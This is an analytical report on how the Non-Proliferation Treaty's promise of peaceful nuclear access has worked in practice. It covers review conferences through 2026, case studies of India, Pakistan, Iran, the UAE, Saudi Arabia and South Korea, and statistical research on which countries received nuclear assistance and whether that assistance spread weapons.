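In 2010 the parties adopted an action plan that included both positions. Action 36 encourages states to use multilaterally agreed guidelines when they write their export controls, without naming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Action 38 calls on all parties to respect the right to "full access" to nuclear material, equipment and technology for peaceful purposes, and Action 39 encourages them to remove "undue constraints inconsistent with the Treaty". The parties did not define an undue constraint, so the suppliers did not concede that any existing rule was one. The plan also supports further talks on fuel guarantees, without affecting rights under the treaty or national choices about the fuel cycle.

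The conference formally adopted only this plan. It took note of the longer review of how the treaty had worked, which was issued on the president's responsibility. According to the review, numerous governments acknowledged that suppliers could write contracts requiring a state that left the treaty to dismantle or return what it had received. Such a clause would give a supplier some remedy if a recipient took the benefits and then left, but recipients have no equivalent clause for a supplier that stops delivering.

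### The failures of 2015, 2022 and 2026

The parties have not agreed on a substantive document since 2010. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the United States blocked the 2015 text over a proposed conference on a Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station. Neither review conference failed over access to technology. Recipients have often complained about export controls, but they have not felt strongly enough to block agreement over that issue alone.

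Delegates argued again over export controls in May 2026, when the committee on peaceful uses discussed a first draft that called for eliminating undue constraints. The United Nations' *Main Committee III* (2026), an automatic transcript, records the debate. Canada said that export controls were not undue constraints, and Norway objected to wording that might present them as a barrier. Japan said that the controls built trust. Britain wanted the document to state that the treaty gives no standalone right to enrichment or reprocessing.

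Cameroon made the most detailed case for the recipients. It proposed that any national or multilateral measure limiting the right to peaceful uses be justified under the treaty and open to periodic review by all the parties. It also wanted the text to state that no arrangement outside the treaty could diminish the rights of non-nuclear-weapon states. These proposals would have allowed export controls to continue but obliged the suppliers' groups to explain individual rules to the states affected by them, which is close to what Malaysia had asked for in 1995.

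China supported the call to remove excessive and discriminatory restrictions, although it has belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group since 2004 and helps decide its rules. Brazil and Argentina resisted a demand for the "highest" levels of safety and security, and preferred the 2010 wording, "appropriate and effective". They worried about who would decide what counted as highest, especially for other countries' programmes. Iran rejected any conditions on peaceful uses and argued that the treaty sets no numerical limit on enrichment, even at 60 per cent.

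By the last day the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, had cut the draft from thirteen pages to eight, keeping a section on peaceful uses. Kimball's editorial *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (2026) notes that the draft would have reaffirmed the consensus decisions of 1995, 2000 and 2010. Reaffirming them would have renewed the promises of exchange and preferential treatment, along with their safeguards conditions, but would not have settled what counts as an undue constraint. The draft also kept general language about attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities and about nuclear safety in war zones. The president had removed a reference to the IAEA's safety principles for Zaporizhzhia, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

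A paragraph on compliance blocked agreement. The US delegation insisted on language faulting Iran, and Iran refused to accept it. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) quotes the last version, which expressed concern about unresolved breaches of safeguards agreements without naming the states responsible, and then stated that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Every non-nuclear-weapon state in the treaty, including Iran, had already accepted that duty under Article II, but the paragraph singled out only Iran. Iran also objected that the conference president had dropped an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear facilities.

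Those attacks bear directly on the promise not to obstruct peaceful uses. In 2010 the parties, including the United States, called on all states to abide by a 2009 IAEA decision against armed attacks on nuclear installations. American representatives argue that Iran has enriched uranium to levels with no civilian purpose. That would be a reason to deny its programme the protection of Article IV, but it is a weaker answer to the 2010 call, which makes no exception for a country suspected of seeking a bomb.

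The president decided not to put the text to the conference, so no government had to block it formally. Elbahtimy, who was in New York for the final day, thought that other disagreements could also have prevented the draft's adoption. He also thought that, after so many deletions, many of the treaty's usual supporters had become indifferent to the draft. The next Review Conference is due in 2031. Until then, the 2010 action plan remains the latest statement on peaceful uses that both suppliers and recipients have accepted, and it predates the suppliers' 2011 rules on enrichment and reprocessing.

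## Five countries compared: did restraint earn access?

In 1995 the treaty's parties promised preferential treatment to the non-nuclear-weapon states that had joined. If suppliers had kept that promise, members that complied should have found it easier to buy reactors, fuel and fuel-making technology than countries that stayed out. India and Pakistan stayed out and built nuclear weapons, while Iran, the United Arab Emirates and South Korea joined. Treaty membership may have mattered less to suppliers than a country's political alignment or its bargaining power, meaning what it could offer suppliers or do without their help.

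### India: from cut-off to exemption

Suppliers built reactors in India in the 1960s, cut the country off after its 1974 nuclear test, and have sold it uranium and reactors freely since 2008.

The Tarapur station kept running after it lost its American fuel. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to license the last disputed shipment, but President Carter overrode the commission, and in September 1980 the Senate upheld him by 48 votes to 46. France then supplied the fuel until the contract ran out in 1993. China, which had not yet joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, took over in 1995. Russia, which was a member, sold fuel in 2001, citing an exception for urgent safety risks that most other members thought did not apply.

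The wider embargo hurt more. Canada abandoned a power station it was helping to build in Rajasthan, so Indian engineers finished it and then built more reactors to the same design. This gave India an independent industry, but the reactors were small and the country had little uranium of its own. By 2008 its reactors were running at roughly half capacity for lack of fuel.

In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced a trade. India would separate its civilian plants from its military ones, open the civilian ones to IAEA inspection, continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and follow the Nuclear Suppliers Group's export rules. The United States would change its own law and ask the group to waive its demand for safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities. American negotiators, with Tarapur in mind, also promised to help India build a fuel reserve and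 find other sellers if deliveries stopped. Congress passed the necessary law, the Hyde Act, in 2006. The group's 45 members approved the exemption in September 2008, after Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out for stricter terms.

India put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards and kept the other eight, along with its weapons plants, closed to inspectors. It signed an additional protocol that critics consider a weak version of the standard text, according to the Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that campaigns for tighter nuclear controls. Kazakhstan, Russia, France and eventually Canada sold it uranium. Russia kept building reactors at Kudankulam under a 1988 deal. The Bush administration had predicted reactor sales for American firms, but the association notes that they have sold India none since the US-India nuclear deal. One reason was a 2010 Indian law that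 exposed suppliers to claims after an accident.

India had shown some restraint, since it had not tested a nuclear weapon after 1998 and had a good record of not exporting weapons technology. But it kept its nuclear weapons and still gained roughly the same access to uranium and reactors that treaty members had received for renouncing them. The exemption did not violate Article III, because safeguards cover what suppliers sell to India. It did contradict the 1995 principles, which made new sales conditional on full safeguards and a binding renunciation of nuclear weapons. The suppliers that voted for the exemption therefore broke a political promise to their fellow treaty members. Treaty members kept one advantage over India, because the suppliers' 2011 rules still exclude it from sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology.

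### Pakistan: one willing supplier

Pakistan's first power reactor came from Canada and began supplying Karachi in 1972. After India's test, Canada asked for stricter conditions, Pakistan refused them, and in 1976 Canada stopped sending fuel and spare parts. Pakistani engineers learned to make the fuel themselves. France's withdrawal from the reprocessing plant closed one route to weapons material, but Pakistan already had another. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had worked for a Dutch contractor to the European enrichment company Urenco, had brought home centrifuge designs. Pakistan used them to enrich uranium for weapons and tested its first bombs in 1998, days after India's second round of tests.

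An alliance with the United States did not restore Pakistan's access. During the 1980s the United States needed Pakistan as a base for resistance to the Soviet army in Afghanistan. It gave Pakistan billions of dollars in aid and largely overlooked its weapons programme, but sold it no reactors.

China agreed in 1991 to build Pakistan a 300-megawatt reactor at Chashma, in the Punjab, before the suppliers' group began requiring full safeguards and long before China joined the group. By 2022 Chinese companies had completed four reactors at Chashma and two much larger ones at Karachi, largely with Chinese loans. Together the six can generate more than 3,000 megawatts, and the companies have since started another at Chashma. The reactors are all under IAEA safeguards, but Pakistan's weapons plants are not.

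When China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, it said it would honor its existing commitments to Pakistan. Other members accepted this for the second Chashma reactor. The United States objected when China later counted the third and fourth reactors as part of the same commitment, but China went ahead. China wanted to support Pakistan, its partner against India, and to sell a Chinese reactor design abroad, which it first did with the Karachi reactors. China had agreed to the 1995 principles, and its later sales contradict them as plainly as the exemption for India does.

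Pakistan asked for an exemption like India's and did not get one. By then Khan's network had sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, so Pakistan could not claim a clean export record as India could. This is the best evidence in the comparison that suppliers rewarded restraint itself, but it is not conclusive, because India was also a much larger market and, for Washington, a more useful counterweight to China.

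Help from the IAEA was steadier and continued through the Canadian cut-off and the weapons tests, while governments were refusing to sell Pakistan anything that could be used for a reactor. The agency has supported Pakistani cancer hospitals and plant breeding, and advised on safety at the Karachi reactor after Canada left.

### Iran before and after the revolution

Iran is a useful test because its treaty status never changed while its relations with suppliers did. It signed on the day the treaty opened for signature and ratified in February 1970 (Pandey, 2026, *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the 'Inalienable Right'*). The United States had already supplied a research reactor in Tehran and weapon-grade uranium to fuel it. In 1974 the Shah announced a plan for 23,000 megawatts of nuclear power. The West German firm Kraftwerk Union began building two reactors at Bushehr on the Gulf coast,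 and the French firm Framatome agreed to build two more. Iran also bought a stake in Eurodif, an enrichment plant in France, and lent about $1 billion towards it. American officials hoped to sell reactors too, and in 1975 they were willing to discuss a reprocessing plant in Iran under multinational ownership.

After the 1979 revolution, the new government cancelled the French order and stopped paying for the Bushehr plant, where the first reactor was mostly complete. Those losses were not the suppliers' fault. Iran's leaders soon changed their minds, but by then the suppliers were no longer willing to sell. West Germany would not finish Bushehr, which Iraq bombed repeatedly during its war with Iran. The United States stopped supplying fuel for the Tehran reactor. Iran kept its stake in Eurodif but received no enriched uranium, and its quarrel with France over the loan lasted until 1991.

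Iran's complaint under Article IV is strongest for those years, because inspectors had reported no breach. The treaty did not require West Germany or France to deliver any particular reactor or shipment, and the war gave them a practical reason to stay away. Still, Iran was a treaty member that had lost nearly all its suppliers because of its politics. Argentina eventually provided new fuel for the Tehran reactor. Russia agreed in 1995 to complete the Bushehr plant, which joined the grid in 2011. Russia supplies the plant's fuel and takes back the spent fuel.

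Iranian officials still cite this history to explain why they want their own enrichment plants. In August 2025 the deputy foreign minister, Majid Takht-Ravanchi, said Iran could accept limits on enrichment but not an end to it. "We need to rely on ourselves, not on empty promises," he said, according to The Media Line's *IAEA Deputy Holds Talks in Tehran*.

This history explains why Iran wanted the plants, but it does not excuse building them in secret. Iran began buying centrifuge technology from Khan's network in 1987 and hid the work until an Iranian opposition group revealed the plant at Natanz in 2002. It had some reason to fear that openness would bring more refusals, since American pressure persuaded China to drop the sale of a uranium-conversion plant in 1997. But the treaty let Iran build an enrichment plant under inspection, and Iran broke its safeguards agreement by failing to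 declare nuclear material and experiments. The IAEA and Western governments also say Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026).

### The 2015 agreement and its collapse

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which Iran concluded in 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, also exchanged access for restraint. Iran limited enrichment to 3.67 per cent and its stock of enriched uranium to 300 kilograms, cut the number of its centrifuges and applied the additional protocol. The other governments lifted sanctions on its nuclear programme and much of its economy, and promised civilian nuclear co-operation, including help in redesigning a reactor at Arak so that it would yield less plutonium.

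The Arms Control Association notes that Iran was complying when President Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018 and restored American sanctions. The United States broke a specific promise. Because the deal was a political agreement outside the treaty, this did not breach Article IV, but it bears on what a state can expect when it exchanges restraint for access. Iran kept to the limits at first, then gradually exceeded them from 2019. It suspended the additional protocol in 2021 and enriched to 60 per cent. Pandey sees this as both a protest and a negotiating tactic. By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, which the IAEA considers enough for as many as ten weapons if enriched further.

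The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations in June 2025. Israel began bombing nuclear and military sites on 13 June, and the United States struck Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan on 22 June. A ceasefire followed two days later, and Iran's parliament voted to suspend co-operation with the agency. In September the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, and Iran's foreign minister agreed on new inspection procedures. By November inspectors had returned to almost all the undamaged sites but to none of the bombed ones.

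American and Iranian negotiators met in Geneva in February 2026, and Oman's foreign minister said they had made significant progress. Within 48 hours, on 28 February, the United States and Israel attacked again, killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In June the United States and Iran agreed on interim terms. The Jerusalem Post reported that they would negotiate a final deal within 60 days, that Iran would not enrich uranium or expand its facilities before that deal, and that Washington would release $25 billion in frozen assets.

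In September the IAEA's board reported Iran's non-compliance to the UN Security Council, and the dispute was still unsettled in November. The United States, Britain, France and Germany said in a statement that the Bushehr power station was the only Iranian site inspectors had visited since February (Israel National News, *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*). On 15 November Iran's deputy foreign minister Kazem Gharibabadi said inspectors would not return to the bombed sites until Iran's conditions were met and the war was definitively over (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA*, 2026). Russia and China supported him in Vienna, saying inspections could fully resume only with guarantees against further attacks.

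Iran's position makes some political sense, because inspectors' visits would reveal to the attackers what their bombs had missed. But its safeguards agreement has no clause allowing a state to suspend it for that reason. The agency no longer knows where the uranium enriched to 60 per cent is, so it cannot rule out diversion. However, Grossi told the Security Council in October that his agency had seen no effort to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities since June 2025.

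The Bushehr reactor is the suppliers' best argument from this case. It uses imported fuel and has raised little concern compared with Iran's enrichment plants, and Russia has kept supplying it. If Iran had been content with that arrangement, it would have had electricity and far fewer enemies. Iran answers that it relied on foreign suppliers before 1979 and that several of them abandoned it.

### The United Arab Emirates: renunciation in exchange for reactors

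The Emirates studied Iran's experience and made the opposite offer. In a policy paper of March 2008, the government renounced domestic enrichment and reprocessing. It also accepted the additional protocol. The preamble to a later Emirati agreement with Japan, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records the commitment to forgo enrichment and reprocessing.

The United States signed a nuclear co-operation agreement with the Emirates under President Bush in January 2009, and a new version under President Obama that May. These deals are called 123 agreements, after the section of American law that sets their conditions. Washington may end co-operation if the Emirates ever acquires an enrichment or reprocessing plant (Congressional Research Service, 2018). American officials later called the Emirates' renunciation of such plants a "gold standard" and urged other buyers to make the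 same commitment, mostly without success.

The reward came quickly, in December 2009, when a South Korean consortium won a contract of about $20 billion to build four reactors at Barakah. Construction began in 2012, and Barakah became the first nuclear power station in the Arab world (Davenport, 2026, *U.S.-Saudi Deal Said to Loosen Nonproliferation Vows*). The last reactor entered service in 2024, and the four now supply about a quarter of the country's electricity. The American agreement mattered even though the builder was Korean, because the reactor design contains American technology.

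Of the five countries, the Emirates comes closest to the exchange of restraint for access that the treaty's supporters describe. But it may not have needed to give up enrichment to get reactors, since Turkey, Egypt and Bangladesh have all bought Russian ones without legally renouncing enrichment. The Emirates got the reactors it preferred, American approval and a reputation for caution in a suspicious region, and it could pay without a supplier's loans.

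The Emirati negotiators also got the United States to confirm that its terms for the Emirates would be no less favourable than those it gave any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East. If another state in the region gets better terms, the Emirates may ask for talks on amending its own agreement, but it does not automatically gain the right to enrich uranium.

The clause faced its first test in 2015, when the nuclear deal allowed Iran to enrich uranium. Members of Congress asked whether the Emirates now wanted to be released from its own limits. The head of the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees America's nuclear weapons and non-proliferation work, said he knew of no such request, Dawn reported. The clause arguably did not apply, because Iran had no co-operation agreement with Washington. Still, Iran had won international acceptance of a limited enrichment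 programme after hiding its enrichment plant, and the Emirates, which had renounced enrichment, had no such programme.

### The Saudi agreement

The clause is much more likely to apply to the agreement that the United States and Saudi Arabia signed in July 2026. Talks had stalled for more than a decade because Riyadh refused to renounce enrichment or accept the additional protocol. Washington dropped both conditions. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had co-written a bill that would have required both when he was a senator.

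According to the Arms Control Association, which reviewed the text, the two governments will first spend two years studying enrichment and uranium conversion. If both then agree in writing, Saudi Arabia may enrich uranium to 5 per cent, and to 20 per cent after another joint study. The United States might build and run the plant and keep Saudi staff away from the machinery, an arrangement known as a "black box". *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) notes that the United States has never supplied enrichment technology under a co-operation agreement. It also cites a Wall Street Journal report that, if the study comes out against enrichment, Saudi Arabia could pursue it alone or with another partner after ten years.

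IAEA inspectors would get short-notice access to sites covered by the American agreement in place of the additional protocol. They would apparently have no right to demand access elsewhere in the country, so the arrangement would be better at detecting diversion from a declared plant than at finding a hidden plant. Saudi leaders have said they would seek a nuclear weapon if Iran got one.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) makes a commercial and strategic case for the deal, describing a partnership worth billions of dollars that would last for decades. Saudi Arabia has long said that it could turn to Russia or China instead, as The Straits Times' *US announces nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia* reports, and that threat was probably a large part of its leverage. The Arms Control Association doubts the threat.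 Neither country has sold Saudi Arabia enrichment technology, the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2011 rules discourage such a sale, and Russia's state nuclear company earns money by selling fuel for the reactors it builds, which gives it a reason not to help customers make their own. China's sales to Pakistan showed that the rules are weak protection, but the point about Russia's commercial interest is persuasive.

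The day after the signing, President Trump said the deal was "totally subject" to Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel. The agreement contains no such condition, and he sent it to Congress unchanged. Congress had 90 days of continuous session to block it. *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, said on 3 December that the agreement should come into force later that month. It added that the Democrats, who won both chambers in November, could still make the agreement hard to carry out.

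If the agreement takes effect, it will reward a state for refusing conditions that its neighbour accepted. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, expects the Emirates to have grounds for reopening its deal, and fears that Qatar and Oman may want the technology too (FDD, 2026). The Emirates has lost little so far, since it has its reactors and Saudi Arabia has not yet built any. But future buyers will know that the "gold standard" terms are negotiable.

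### South Korea: a large industry that needs permission

South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 and gave up the French reprocessing plant the next year. In a 1992 joint declaration, both Koreas promised not to have enrichment or reprocessing plants, a promise North Korea broke. South Korea has built one of the world's largest nuclear industries, with 26 working reactors and exports that include the Barakah reactors. American firms supplied its early reactors, and Korean engineers learned to design their own from American models.

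South Korea has no commercial enrichment plant and buys enriched uranium abroad, including from Russia. Its spent fuel is filling the storage pools at its power stations. Under its agreement with the United States, it needs American consent to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel covered by the agreement. The current version, from 2015, created a joint commission that could approve enrichment below 20 per cent, but for ten years the commission approved none. Japan, by contrast, had advance American consent to reprocess. Washington was cautious partly because it wanted North Korea to disarm and partly because South Korea had wanted nuclear weapons in the 1970s.

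In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium with lasers in 2000, some of it close to weapon grade, without telling the IAEA. The agency's board expressed serious concern but did not report the country to the Security Council. Much of the difference from Iran's treatment is justified, because South Korea's quantities were minute by comparison and it disclosed the work and co-operated. It probably also helped that its closest ally, the United States, sat on the board.

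The American position changed in November 2025. In a joint fact sheet from Presidents Trump and Lee Jae Myung, the United States supported a process that could lead to civilian enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, and approved South Korean nuclear-powered submarines. The two governments are discussing the submarines separately because the fuel has a military use. Formal talks opened on 2 June 2026, as The Straits Times' *US, South Korea discuss nuclear cooperation in security talks* reports. After the Saudi deal, Seoul sought the same enrichment right as Riyadh, according to Noude's *Nucléaire : Séoul veut le même droit d'enrichir l'uranium que l'Arabie saoudite* (2026).

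In late October an American official in Seoul said he saw opportunities on enrichment and reprocessing but "there are a lot of issues", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. sees scope for nuclear fuel-cycle cooperation with Korea*. South Korea would have to use its own enrichment technology or another country's, because the United States does not plan to transfer any.

South Korea now has more to bargain with than at any time since the 1970s. The United States wants to quadruple its nuclear capacity to 400 gigawatts by 2050, but few of its firms have recent experience building reactors. A US official called Korean companies "almost mandatory" partners (Park 2026, *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'*). South Korea has been an ally and a treaty member for fifty years, but neither won it permission to enrich uranium. Washington began to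 reconsider when it needed Korean builders, although demands in Seoul for nuclear submarines and worry about North Korea's arsenal also played a part.

### Treaty membership, alliance or bargaining power?

| Country | Treaty position and restraint | What it obtained | What suppliers refused or withdrew | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Outside; tested in 1974 and 1998, then stopped testing and put 14 reactors under safeguards | Tarapur; since 2008, uranium and reactors from abroad | Fuel and equipment after 1974; enrichment and reprocessing technology still barred | The tests, then its value to Washington as a market and partner |
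| Pakistan | Outside; tested in 1998; safeguards only on civilian plants | IAEA projects; six Chinese reactors | Canadian fuel, French reprocessing plant, an exemption like India's | Weapons work and the Khan network; China's interest in a partner |
| Iran | Member since 1970; hid enrichment work | Research reactor, Bushehr, sanctions relief from 2016 to 2018 | Western reactors and fuel after 1979; the benefits of the 2015 agreement | The revolution, later its own breaches, then American withdrawal |
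| United Arab Emirates | Member; renounced enrichment and reprocessing | Four Korean reactors, with American approval | Enrichment, by its own choice | Accepted terms that suited suppliers, and could pay |
| South Korea | Member; no commercial fuel-making plants | A large reactor industry and exports | Consent to enrich and reprocess, now under negotiation | Fear of proliferation, then American need for its industry |

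Treaty membership was a poor predictor of access. Pakistan has six Chinese reactors despite being outside the treaty, while Iran, a member, has one imported power reactor. India has had access to the world uranium market since 2008 without giving up its weapons. Membership still had commercial value. The Emirates could take bids from several countries and contract with several fuel suppliers, whereas Pakistan has depended on China for three decades. India needed years of American diplomacy to get what a compliant member could normally buy without an exemption.

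Formal alliances predicted access no better. South Korea is the only one of the five that has had a mutual defence treaty with the United States throughout the period, and it waited longest for a concession on enrichment. Pakistan's partnership with Washington in the 1980s brought it weapons and money but no reactors. Informal political alignment with a capable supplier was a much better predictor. Iran is the clearest example, because it lost access after 1979, when its alignment changed but its treaty status did not. Pakistan's relationship with China and India's with the United States also fit this pattern.

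Bargaining power best explains changes in the terms, especially on enrichment. India, Saudi Arabia and South Korea all gained concessions when a supplier wanted their markets, industry or support against a rival. Their restraint mattered mainly as the minimum needed to defend a sale, which Pakistan could not meet in 2008. The Emirates offered the most restraint and received what it asked for, but it has so far gained no lasting advantage over a neighbour that offered less. Iran's stockpile also gave it leverage, in 2015 and again in 2026, but the country suffered sanctions and two bombing campaigns as a result.

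Alignment with a willing supplier is therefore the best predictor of whether these countries got reactors, and bargaining power is the best predictor of how strict the conditions were. Five cases cannot establish a general rule. These cases are well known because suppliers and recipients quarrelled over them or because their terms were unusual, and all five countries were strategically important, large or rich. A typical member, such as Ghana or Uruguay, has complied for decades without asking for an enrichment plant or having much to offer a supplier. The treaty may have served such countries better or worse than this comparison suggests.

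The explanations are also hard to separate. Iran's revolution changed the country's government, alliances and willingness to pay in the same year, and India grew richer as it moved closer to Washington. Bargaining power is hard to measure before a concession, so an observer can always find some afterwards in a country that did well. Much of the evidence on the Saudi deal comes from critics in Washington, and two confidential side letters may contain some of the deal's most important terms.

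## Statistical studies of who received nuclear help and what they did with it

Countries like Ghana and Uruguay seldom appear in accounts of nuclear trade because nobody quarrelled over them. Political scientists have tried to include them by analyzing data on nearly every country in every year since the 1940s or 1950s. Some studied which countries suppliers chose to help, while others studied whether the countries that got help became more likely to seek nuclear weapons. Researchers disagree about how the help affected the pursuit of weapons, partly because suppliers did not choose recipients at random.

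### How suppliers chose

Matthew Fuhrmann of Texas A&M University has studied the suppliers' choices in the most detail. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), he analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear co-operation agreements that pairs of governments signed between 1950 and 2000. He explains the method in his 2008 thesis, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*.

Fuhrmann paired 23 suppliers, including the United States, the Soviet Union, Argentina and Yugoslavia, with every potential recipient country. For each pair in each year, he recorded whether the supplier had signed an agreement to provide nuclear equipment, materials or knowledge. He left out agreements that covered only farming or industrial uses, non-proliferation pledges or future talks. He used logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the odds of a yes-or-no event while the others stay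 the same.

His political factors were whether the two countries had a defence pact, a common enemy or a recent military clash, and whether the recipient was a democracy or a rival of a superpower. His economic factors included the size of both economies, the distance between them and the price of oil. To test whether countries that showed nuclear restraint received more help, he also recorded whether the recipient belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and whether it had at least explored building nuclear weapons.

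Strategic ties explained the agreements much better than restraint did. Suppliers favoured their allies and the enemies of their enemies. India, for example, helped Vietnam from the late 1990s, which Fuhrmann attributes to their shared concern about China. Democracies also favoured other democracies, though the thesis had found only mixed support for this. Fuhrmann found very little evidence that suppliers used civilian help to reward states for renouncing weapons. In the thesis, treaty membership was associated with less help, and an interest in weapons with more. This is the reverse of the preferential treatment that the parties promised treaty members in 1995.

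This result covers far more countries than the comparison of India, Pakistan, Iran, the Emirates and South Korea, and it agrees with that comparison. But it is based on the number of agreements, so an agreement on reactor safety counts as much as one for a power station. Fuhrmann used agreements because nobody has complete records of nuclear trade. James Keeley, who compiled the list, warned that governments sometimes sign an agreement and trade little, or trade without signing one. The data also cover half a century, starting twenty years before the treaty came into force, so they reflect more than how suppliers behaved under Article IV.

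The pairs of countries that signed the most nuclear agreements were mostly pairs of rich countries. Between 1945 and 2003 France and the United States signed 55 agreements, Germany and the United States 53, and Japan and the United States 51. The United States was in 15 of the top 25 pairs. Only five of the 25 included a developing country, and Brazil was in four of those. If the number of agreements is a fair guide, the treaty's "fullest possible exchange" took place mainly among states that already had nuclear industries.

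Fuhrmann's data end in 2000. In *Post-Cold War Civilian Nuclear Cooperation And Implications For Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2016), Nguyen and Yim ran a regression on co-operation after the Cold War and put more weight on commerce. They also discuss newer uranium exporters and multinational companies, which are less likely than a superpower to choose customers based on alliances.

### Ordinary help as a temptation

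Fuhrmann's second article that year, *Spreading Temptation* (2009), used the agreements to study what recipients did next. He argued that a country that already has a research reactor and trained physicists from civilian help needs to spend less on a bomb, so its leaders may seek one in response to a threat that would not have moved them before. He expected recipients to be more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete one, especially if they faced a security threat. His statistical tests supported this, and he found the same link in brief studies of India and Pakistan.

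Other critics of nuclear trade had focused on enrichment and reprocessing. Fuhrmann found a higher risk of proliferation even from help that suppliers considered harmless, such as training scientists or providing research reactors, and concluded that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof". If he is right, American officials were wrong to treat training as a modest risk.

Fuhrmann's work on suppliers suggests another explanation for at least part of this pattern. Suppliers often helped countries that shared their enemies, and a country with a dangerous enemy has more reason to want a bomb. States already interested in weapons also got more help, so some agreements may have followed that interest instead of causing it. Fuhrmann acknowledged in his thesis that governments in dangerous regions might look for civilian help wherever they could find it. Researchers can adjust for recorded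 rivalries and clashes, but no dataset records a government's fears or private decisions.

*Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010) collects replies to the article. One respondent, Matthew Kroenig of Georgetown University, had already made a narrower claim about which kinds of help spread weapons.

### Fuel-making plants and bomb designs

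In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) examined only "sensitive" assistance, which he defined as help designing or building nuclear weapons, transfers of significant amounts of weapon-grade material, or help building enrichment or reprocessing plants that could make such material. He excluded reactors, scientific exchanges and fuel services. He therefore did not count India as a recipient, although it made its first device with plutonium from a donated reactor.

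Twelve countries received sensitive help between the late 1950s and 2000, from the Soviet Union, France, China, Italy, West Germany and Pakistan. In separate work, Kroenig found that a supplier's strategic position best explained whether it gave such help, and he found no support for commercial motives. A country was more likely to help if it shared an enemy with the recipient and was not vulnerable to superpower pressure, and less likely if it was much more powerful than the recipient. The Soviet Union lent China the main parts of two fuel-making plants between 1958 and 1960, partly because it feared an American attack on the Chinese mainland.

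Kroenig measured the effect using data on 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. He used a hazard model to estimate how different factors changed the chance that a country without nuclear weapons would get its first one at any given time. With no other factors in the model, recipients of sensitive help were roughly 28 times as likely as other countries to get one. After he allowed for income, industry, rivalries, alliances, type of government and trade, they were about eight times as likely. Among the 18 countries that already had weapons programmes, recipients were still more than four times as likely to succeed.

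The result held when Kroenig changed the dates on which countries acquired weapons, when he dropped the other factors one at a time, and when he removed China, Israel and Pakistan in turn. He also used matching, which compares each recipient with the most similar country that got no such help. This was a sensible precaution because the recipients were unusual. About three quarters of the observations for recipients came from countries with substantial heavy industry, against less than a quarter of the others, and the share with a long-standing rival differed by about as much. Matching raised the estimated effect to about thirteen times.

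These ratios depend on very few countries. Nine states acquired nuclear weapons by 2000, and only three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive help. North Korea, another recipient, tested a bomb in 2006. The other eight recipients, including Japan, Brazil and Taiwan, have never built one.

Several suppliers also intended to strengthen the recipient's military. France gave Israel a weapon design as well as a reprocessing plant. A supplier deciding whether to sell a civilian fuel plant learns little from that case, since a bomb design obviously helps a government that wants a bomb. The sales to Japan and Brazil are more comparable, and neither led to a weapon.

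Kroenig also argues that countries without enough foreign help failed to sustain weapons programmes. His main example is Egypt, which asked the Soviet Union and then China for sensitive help and got none. But his list of recipients includes Egypt, for French help with reprocessing from 1980, so the case is weak evidence of what happens when suppliers refuse.

In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) studied the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, the most widely available source of nuclear help, which earlier researchers had ignored. Using data on its projects since 1972, they found that countries that received projects related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. The effect was large and statistically significant.

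This is a reason to be careful with a small part of the programme, but it does little to justify delaying a machine for treating cancer. Even for fuel-cycle projects, the direction of causation is uncertain, because a government already considering a bomb had good reason to propose them.

### Power reactors

As a form of nuclear help, a power reactor falls between a training course and an enrichment plant. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) studied power reactors directly, recording whether each country had one in operation or under construction and ignoring agreements and research reactors. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data had signed agreements on nuclear power but never begun to build a power reactor. Miller also thought it almost a tautology to say that general nuclear knowledge goes with nuclear weapons, since nobody can build a bomb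 without it.

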